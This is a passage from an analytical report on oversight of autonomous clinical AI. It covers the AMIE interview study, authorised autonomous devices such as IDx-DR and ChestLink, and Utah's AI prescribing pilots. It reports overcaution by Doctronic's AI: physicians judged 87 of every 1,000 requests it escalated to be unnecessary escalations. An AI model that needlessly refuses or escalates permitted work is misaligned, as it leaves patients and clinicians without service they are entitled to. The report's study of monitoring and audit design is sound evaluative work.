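No supervisor stopped a chat. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added something three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published version, reports that supervisors made corrections or additions in up to six chats.

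No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. The researchers also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, so the limit for each version alone is about 6%. The additions are more informative than the absence of stops. Two of the three concerned emergencies, where an AI acting alone would have left a gap. Neither patient came to harm, but two such gaps per hundred chats would mean 20,000 a year in a service with a million chats a year.

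AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top diagnosis was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as those of the patients' clinicians, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had usually received AMIE's transcript and could examine the patient, so the study did not compare AI alone with clinicians alone. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it could depend on the judgement of a clinician who had read AMIE's suggestions. This would make AMIE look more accurate.

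The patients were at relatively low risk because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients who should have been excluded still got through because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their visit. This became clear during the chats. An autonomous service that relies on booking information to screen out unsuitable patients would have the same problem.

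The study provides early evidence that AMIE can interview selected patients under close supervision. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no comparison group. The researchers planted no errors, so the share of errors the supervisors would catch is unknown. The study also shows that careful review can be demanding, since one physician watched the whole chat and a second saw the patient. In 16 of 60 surveys completed after the visits, clinicians reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand, so a hospital that counted them as a second check would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

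### Weak review and adequate monitoring

None of these studies compared per-case review with monitoring. They compared people who review or use AI with AI working alone, without audits, alarms or anyone with the power to suspend it. If review turns out to be useless for some task, a hospital can drop it without making patients less safe, but the AI will still make errors, and these studies did not test whether monitoring would catch them in time.

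The JAMA article says that humans "in (or on) the loop" who correct errors are likely to worsen the results, but it doesn't argue for monitoring as a substitute either. If so, clinicians who take over escalated cases are also likely to worsen the results, unless they still do better than the AI on those cases. A supervisor that sends clinicians mostly false alarms gives them many chances to override a correct decision.

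Review may also be worth keeping in case the AI's error rate rises. Suppose clinicians catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs. Review then prevents as many errors as it adds when the AI's error rate is about 2%. If an update doubles that rate to 4%, review immediately prevents more errors than it adds, but a service without review is unprotected until monitoring detects the change. With one decision in ten audited, the CUSUM chart described earlier takes about 5,000 decisions to detect it, and about 200 of those decisions are errors. Clinicians reviewing every case would have stopped about 100 of those errors and added about 48 wrong overrides.

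Auditors don't share all the weaknesses of reviewers, however. For the longer term, Price proposes testing AI with minimal clinician oversight and then auditing random samples. Reviewing 10,000 renewals for 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. In the same time, clinicians could audit 1,000 renewals for five minutes each, long enough to open the laboratory record and reach a decision before seeing the AI's. They would learn far more about how often the AI fails, but the audit would come too late to protect patients whose prescriptions had already gone out.

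## Devices already authorised to decide without a clinician

Regulators have already allowed a few medical systems to act without a clinician reviewing each case, and these systems are the closest precedents for autonomous clinical AI. When regulators originally authorised them, they relied mainly on testing before release, the narrowness of the task, and the chance to correct an error before it did lasting harm. Monitoring across patients had little to do with those decisions.

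### IDx-DR and its two answers

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR, which its maker now calls LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic check for it. A staff member photographs both eyes. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then reports either "more than mild" retinopathy, with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with an instruction to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to give a result, the clinic has to retest or refer the patient. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or any other eye disease.

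The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The main evidence comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which expert readers graded without knowing the software's answer. This was a demanding reference standard because the software could be marked wrong for missing disease that its own photographs didn't show.

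Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them and missed 25, and it also flagged 65 of the other 621 patients. Abràmoff and colleagues corrected for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited and estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The true sensitivity could be below its target, since the confidence interval extended down to 81.8%. But in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had found only 33–73% of cases by the same standard.

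About one in 23 patients with a negative result had the disease. In the decision reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA accepts this risk because retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it. If each screening independently missed 13% of cases, two in a row would miss fewer than 2%. The same software may miss the same eye twice, but retinopathy is easier to detect as it gets worse, and IDx-DR flagged every patient in the trial with a more advanced grade. The FDA also relies on patients' annual visits to an eye specialist, which is a weak safeguard for people who are screened in primary care because they don't make those visits.

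Monitoring hardly features in the FDA's decision. The agency lists clinical testing, software checks, a protocol for software changes, and labelling as ways to reduce the risk of missed disease. The federal rule for this type of device, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, adds training for camera operators, but its special requirements do not include measuring accuracy after release. The maker must still report injuries, as with any device. The maker also accepts contractual liability for the software, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement.

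Later devices have also relied on trials before release. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials of the AEYE-DS system, with over 1,200 patients in total.

### Retinal screening in everyday use

American clinics have been slow to adopt AI detection of diabetic retinopathy. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, describes an analysis of records from nearly five million patients with diabetes, of whom only 3,440 had an AI eye examination between 2021 and 2023. The rate barely changed over those years. The maker of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, so many of them may use it rarely.

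Autonomous AI can improve access to screening. In a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, 100% of those offered an AI examination at their clinic completed their eye screening (*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*), compared with 22% of those told to see an eye doctor (*Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*).

Results on accuracy depend heavily on the photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of them, and the software could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. In the American trial, it had given a result for 96.1% of patients. The German researchers did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, which nearly a quarter of the American patients had needed,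 and did not allow retakes after the software rejected an image. Among the German patients who did get a result, the software overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%, so most errors would lead to unnecessary referrals rather than missed disease.

Performance can change quickly without any change to the software. On one camera operator's first day, the software rejected 46.9% of image sets. By the fourth day of training it rejected none, but after the operator had a 196-day break, it rejected 18.8%. A clinic can track the rejection rate every day without a reference standard, which makes it one of the cheapest useful forms of monitoring.

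The best post-release audit comes from India, where Google's ARDA system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew random samples about once a quarter between 2019 and 2023 and had three ophthalmologists grade each image. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. ARDA rated the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

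The audit included only 146 severe cases, so by the rule of three, the true share without a referral could be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean about 450 more were not referred. They also excluded images on which the graders could not agree, which were probably the hardest. At many sites an ophthalmologist also reviewed or examined the patients, so ARDA was not always working alone.

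The audit would also be slow to detect a decline. Distinguishing 90% sensitivity from 97% takes about 70 severe cases, and the audit found about eight per quarter, so it would need more than two years. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large published report on how an authorised eye AI performed after release. It appeared seven years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays

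ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on some chest X-rays without a radiologist reading the images. In 2022 it received the CE mark needed to sell a medical device in Europe, in the second-highest of four risk classes. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* explains that ChestLink reports only X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves any with a suspected abnormality to a radiologist. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays to estimate what share of daily X-rays it could report, typically 15–40%. European law then requires Oxipit to collect safety data and update its safety report every year.

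Researchers in Copenhagen tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients, using thoracic radiologists' readings as the reference standard (AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The Copenhagen researchers counted even minor chronic changes as abnormal, so the ten errors were not necessarily dangerous.

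The error rate is high partly because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. If only 5% of X-rays were abnormal and the software performed equally well, about one in 600 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. A hospital therefore can't infer the safety of automatic reports from sensitivity alone.

Three much larger studies of other systems in Vasilev and colleagues' review show the opposite problem.

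| Place | X-rays | Cleared by the AI | Errors among those cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 315,491 | 1 in 1,088 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

An audit of cleared X-rays would find about one error per thousand in all three places, even though the Indian system missed a third of abnormal X-rays. Disease was so rare there that even poor detection left few errors among the cleared images. To notice such a failure, auditors need to know how common disease is as well as how many X-rays were wrongly cleared.

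The Moscow result looks too good. The count includes no false alarms and implies that 45% of people at routine check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, while the review puts the usual share at 1–20%. Perhaps every X-ray left for a radiologist was counted as abnormal. Vasilev also led the Moscow study. The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, but it rated five of its 11 studies as having a high risk of bias.

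Britain doesn't allow this kind of reporting, because its radiation rules require a human to sign every report. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that removing radiologists would also end the usual audits of discrepancies between readers. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of cleared X-rays. If the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a CUSUM chart like the one described earlier would need roughly 10,000 re-read X-rays to detect the change. Nash and colleagues add that a normal X-ray doesn't always mean the patient is well. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

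Hospitals in Norway and the Netherlands have begun trying or using ChestLink, and the approach is spreading to other kinds of imaging. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without a radiologist's direct review.

### Automated insulin delivery

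Automated insulin delivery gives software more power than either imaging system does, because it treats the patient directly. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a program raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from a pump. Most of these programs use conventional control formulas rather than machine learning, so they are a precedent for autonomy more than for AI. The user usually still has to enter meals.

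The safeguards work within minutes. The program caps the rate of insulin delivery and reduces or stops delivery when glucose is low or falling towards a low level. If the program loses the sensor signal, it returns to a preset rate, and alarms warn the user. Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, but the user can eat sugar to counteract it.

The FDA approved the first system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. The main trial followed 123 people for three months and recorded no cases of severe low blood sugar. That is about 31 years of use in total, so the true rate could still have been about one case every ten years of use. As a condition of approval, the FDA required a further study after approval to monitor how the system performed across patients in everyday life.

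In a later study, *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021) followed 9,010 users of another system. The typical share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 64% to 74% and stayed there for a year. The study did not include people who stopped using the system early, so it may overstate the benefit.

Continuous glucose monitoring can't prevent faults elsewhere in the system. In 2024, an update to the iPhone app for the same pump made the app crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA reported 224 injuries in its recall notice. Users could see that the pump had stopped, whereas a patient whose X-ray is wrongly cleared has no such sign of the error.

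### Why performance in use is hard to measure

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, a legal analysis in the Journal of Law and the Biosciences, give four reasons why monitoring autonomous products after release may not be enough:

- Patients in ordinary care vary much more than those in trials, so it is hard to tell how far the product affected their results.
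- By an FDA estimate, people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices, and processing a report can take months.
- The users are patients, who can't judge the product's performance as well as physicians can.
- The data arrive after treatment, too late to protect the patients they describe.

The first three are measurement problems, which better data can reduce. Brant and colleagues avoided the second and third by auditing random images instead of waiting for patients to complain. The fourth remains however good the data are, but it matters little for a mild case of retinopathy that the next screening will catch.

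Morrell and colleagues propose borrowing from the rules for nurse practitioners, which differ between US states. The FDA would let the lowest-risk products operate independently and place others under a written agreement with a trained physician, whose level of oversight would vary.

### Whether the precedents extend to language-model agents

Four features help to explain why regulators could accept these devices. An LLM agent lacks most of them if its tasks are open-ended.

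| | Retinal screening | Normal chest X-rays | Automated insulin delivery | Open-ended LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Refer or rescreen | Report as normal or leave to a radiologist | Adjust one drug | Many kinds of decision |
| Reference standard | Expert grading of better images | Radiologists' judgement, though definitions of "normal" vary | Measured glucose | Different for each decision, and often missing |
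| Feedback | Often a year | Weeks to years, if ever | Minutes | Minutes to years, if ever |
| Reversing an error | Usually possible if the patient returns | Depends on the disease and the delay | Usually possible if someone acts quickly | Depends on the action |

A narrow task makes thorough testing feasible. The IDx-DR trial needed 900 patients to test one kind of decision, and the device's sensitivity was still uncertain by several percentage points. Similar evidence for an agent that makes 50 kinds of decision would require about 45,000 patients, or fewer if developers could show that some evidence carries over between tasks. IDx-DR's developers also fixed the software before the trial, while an agent may depend on several companies' products. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* notes that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt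 it and others may add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability.

With the devices already authorised, it is also easy to recognise when the software should not decide. IDx-DR, for example, has a separate algorithm that checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view of each photograph. An LLM agent can also abstain, but no equally simple measurement shows whether it has all the facts it needs. A conversation can look complete even when it omits the patient's use of a salt substitute.

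Developers could give an agent some of these features by limiting what it may do. An agent that only adjusts one heart-failure drug, within fixed limits and with a potassium test after each change, would have a narrow task and an objective measurement of the result. Its errors would still take longer to correct than an insulin pump's, because the test might take days and the patient might not attend. The agent would therefore have to stop increasing the dose when a result was missing. Good results with that drug would support autonomy for those dose changes but would be poor evidence about the same agent's advice on chest pain.

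## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Regulators let the earlier devices act alone largely based on trials done before release. Utah is instead testing staged autonomy, in which clinicians review fewer of an AI's decisions as good results accumulate. The state has signed agreements with five companies whose software would renew prescriptions, start treatment or plan care. Doctronic, whose software would handle the lisinopril renewal, launched first, in January 2026. In early November a physician still had to approve each of its renewals, so its results so far come only from supervised use.

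### A temporary waiver of enforcement

Utah allows AI prescribing trials through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that relax certain state rules for one company and one product for a limited time. It hasn't rewritten its rules on who may prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also sign each agreement, and the main purpose is to learn whether the rules should change. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of the same length, though Doctronic's contract mentions only one. Doctronic signed in October 2025, so its pilot is presumably running on an extension.

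The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's software as long as the company keeps to the terms. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

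The waiver also protects the physician whose name appears on each renewal. Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the division will not discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The named physician may still face a malpractice claim, but has much less to fear from the licensing authority and so has less reason to check the work. The office tells the public that a practitioner is accountable for every order and that licensing standards for clinicians have not changed, which is only partly true for Doctronic.

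The state has broad power to stop the pilot. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice. To help the office decide, the company must send a monthly report with:

- the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied
- how many of each group physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed
- complaints from users
- a random selection of cases, with names removed

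Doctronic must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but the contract sets no deadline for doing so. If a fault begins just after one report, it may take a month to appear in the figures.

### Doctronic's drugs and phases

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, along with blood thinners and contraceptives. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company left out all injectables. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, leaving 190 drugs on the list.

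A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The other triggers are less precise. One is clinical complexity above a "predetermined" threshold that the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

Published accounts disagree about when the AI may start acting alone. *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, states that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement as signed set the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs, but the state later amended it, so both versions have been correct at some point. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has given its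 approval.

Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. Under the agreement, phase two covers the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision after the prescription has gone out. Sampling of 5–10% begins only in phase three. The office lists no contract change that alters this.

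The amendment improves on the old rule, under which 250 reviews consisting mostly of blood-pressure renewals could have moved blood thinners to phase two as well. Doctronic could now be at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale for one group of drugs and at A2 for another. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

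Testing drugs in groups can still miss a risky drug among safer ones. The class that contains the blood thinners has five drugs, one of which is aspirin. If only 25 of its 250 prescriptions were for rivaroxaban, a much stronger drug, and none of those 25 had errors, the true error rate for rivaroxaban could still be as high as 11%. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the test a little, because renewals by the same person are not independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

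The contract also sets no values that Doctronic must reach on the phase one measures, which include how often physicians agree with the AI. The office therefore has to decide whether the results are good enough after it has seen them.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied partly on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI and the clinicians had the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for six years is still safe. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum that credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but criticised the limited evidence before deployment.

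In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, according to TechTarget, escalated the other 28% to a physician. The next table shows these percentages as counts per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
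| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **AI escalated** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is too generous to use as a measure of safety because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. For a fair comparison, the second physician should also have reviewed a random sample of the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

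Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They know the system well, but their employer benefits when they agree with it. More importantly, they judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If that information is missing a fact that makes renewal unsafe, both reviewers may approve it anyway, as in the lisinopril example.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. Under the original rule, the pilot could have left phase one after 250 patients. It was still in phase one at seven months, so the first five months probably produced no more than about 250 cases. If there were 250, the AI recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither physician accepted. With the margin of error, the 91% would range from about 86% to 95%.

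After about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic's own analyses, summarised in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These findings are reassuring about everyday errors but not about rare ones. Even if all 180 renewals in the example were harmless, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.7%. A physician also approved each renewal before the pharmacy received it, so the safety record reflects the physician's review as well as the AI's performance. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office judged that existing safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

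In *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the licensing board, Utah officials say that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is a sensible benchmark, since no reviewer can be expected to agree with everyone, but it can't show whether the AI had all the facts.

The overly cautious escalations create a temptation to loosen the system, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so could spare physicians up to 87 unnecessary cases per 1,000 requests. But unless the software can distinguish those cases from the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate, it will approve some of the 193 too. A retuned system is also a new version, so the count of its first 250 prescriptions should arguably restart from zero.

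There is even less evidence of benefit. At the launch, the state promised to track adherence, access, safety and cost and to publish its findings (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026)). After three months it had only anecdotes, such as those about support in several languages and service at night. It has scheduled most measures of benefit for the later phases. That sequence protects patients, but the office could allow the AI to act alone before knowing whether it helps anyone.

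The pilot may also run out of time. At 50 prescriptions a month, nine groups would need 45 months to reach 250 each, even if patients spread their requests evenly. The pilot can last at most 36 months. Unless many more people use the service, only the most requested groups are likely to leave phase one.

### The licensing board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that proceeding without consulting them potentially put patients at risk, and that people on outdated treatment might stay on it for months or years if nobody reassessed them.

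The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also told the board that such letters should come out of public meetings, and reminded it that its role is advisory.

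Their main reason for refusing was that the pilot was already operating safely, since a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it doesn't justify phases two and three, which are the purpose of the pilot, because physicians no longer review renewals in those phases before prescriptions go out.

The department invited the board to look at agreement and escalation rates as they came in. Neither rate would reveal a patient who stays on the wrong dose because nobody has the relevant test result.

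Relations between the board and the office have improved since then. The board now has a working group that meets the office regularly and comments on new proposals, about 40 of which are mentioned in the slides. The office says the board is "well placed" to point out where a pilot's oversight is weak.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic does not have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a note that a specialist has stopped a drug. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options:

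- **A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one or the other on the first or second visit. A patient who declines can still get a renewal, and the company records the reason.
- **C:** Nothing changes.

The office recommended B, arguing that ordinary renewals are often made with no better information. Clinicians work through queues of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist can dispense a 30-day supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

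These comparisons are somewhat persuasive, since a rule that only the AI has to follow could send patients to a service that is no safer. But the office concedes that they are "not a complete defense" of Doctronic. The pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can do a physical examination. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic's pilot covers.

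Option A may restrict access less than the office suggests. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and warns that option A would shut many of them out. But these patients could still qualify by accepting the free video appointment. Option A would exclude only people who have no retrievable record and also refuse to speak to a clinician, and nobody knows how many there are.

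Another argument is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. The memorandum states that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but this is true only if "routine" means very frequent. The list leaves out warfarin and lithium, which need frequent blood tests, but includes lisinopril, spironolactone and metformin. In the same memorandum, the office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs.

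The choice between A and B could determine whether the man taking lisinopril gets his renewal without a potassium test. Under A, either Doctronic would retrieve his record or a clinician would talk to him. The record wouldn't mention the salt substitute, but it would show no recent potassium test, and that should be enough to stop the renewal until he has one. Under B, he can decline both the record check and the conversation because he is in a hurry, and the renewal goes ahead.

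The office also argued that option A would add little safety because of the physician's review in phase one. That makes option B reasonable for now, but the office should reconsider it before any group of drugs moves to phase two, when the record becomes more important.

The memorandum is much stricter for some drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and another every six months. Chlorthalidone, a drug that removes fluid, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Rules like these would catch the lisinopril error. There is no obvious reason to require a test for chlorthalidone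 but not for spironolactone.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the limit lifted for renewals in the pilot. The slides for the board list clearer liability terms and better requirements for records among the pilot's improvements.

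### Legion Health, Nolla Health and the October expansion

Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as those for depression and anxiety. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. According to TechRepublic, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. Taken literally, 24 business hours could mean three working days, which is far too slow to be the only response to a suicidal patient.

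In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots. Nolla Health's is the most ambitious because its AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will assess adult women and design pelvic-floor exercises and care plans. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide care without human review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun by 8 October.

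The table compares the three pilots for which the state or the press has described the stages in detail.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne creams |
| Physician approves first | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to move on | No published figure | Over 98% | At least 95% |
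| Physician reviews all afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| After that | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |
| Latest reported phase | One, in November 2026 | None reported | One, in October 2026 |

Legion's pass marks are the clearest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and requires over 99% agreement on the next 1,000, which means at most nine disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass the first test about nine times in ten, but one with a rate of 3% would still pass about one time in eight. The second test is much harder to pass by luck, since a system with a true rate of 2% would pass it about one time in 200.

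Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first test at either 91% or 97%. Doctronic's list includes sertraline, a common depression drug of the kind Legion renews, so the state could let one company renew a drug without prior review on weaker results than it demands from another. The disagreements in the two pilots may not be comparable, since a request for more information is milder than a refusal, which is a reason to define disagreement the same way for every pilot.

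Acne creams are a sensible choice for a first prescription because most side effects are mild and patients can usually reverse them by stopping the cream. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and it may not prescribe tablets. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits make its task closer to the narrow tasks of the authorised devices than Doctronic's, which covers 190 drugs. Applying the limits still depends partly on patients answering honestly and completely, because a photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is pregnant.

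Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases, which would meet its 95% target but not Legion's. A lower target is defensible for a cream, though a single missed pregnancy could matter more than ten disagreements about which cream to use. The office seems to recognise this, because such pilots can advance only if the AI has also never missed a compulsory stopping rule. A few hundred cases will test those rules properly only if they include enough patients who should trigger them.

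The details of Nolla's stages are unclear. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. For pilots that start treatment, the office's FAQ describes approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10%. A physician reviewing daily can stop a wrong prescription up to six days earlier than one reviewing weekly.

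Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. The office replies that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't answer her questions.

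### Outside evaluators and the 24-hour rule

The state has started to check the companies' figures. It announced partnerships with outside evaluators at the same time as the new pilots (Utah Department of Commerce). An independent review of Doctronic's data had already begun by then. The office says auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs and test the safeguards, and that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

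This answers the objection that company physicians evaluate their own company's system, but it doesn't supply facts missing from the conversation. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, allows the company to share individual patients' data for outside checks only after removing anything that identifies them. That protects privacy, but it also prevents auditors from opening patients' laboratory records or calling them. To find errors that the conversation doesn't reveal, the state would need a second kind of audit, in which some patients agree in advance to let a clinician see their records.

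In the newer pilots that start treatment, a company must tell the state within 24 hours of learning of a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure. The AI can then no longer act alone, and physicians go back to approving every case. The contract with Doctronic has no such deadline, and adding one before phase two would be simple. For errors like the potassium one, however, most of the delay comes before the 24 hours begin, while the patient and doctors work out that the renewal caused the illness.

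## What regulators, medical bodies and scholars would require

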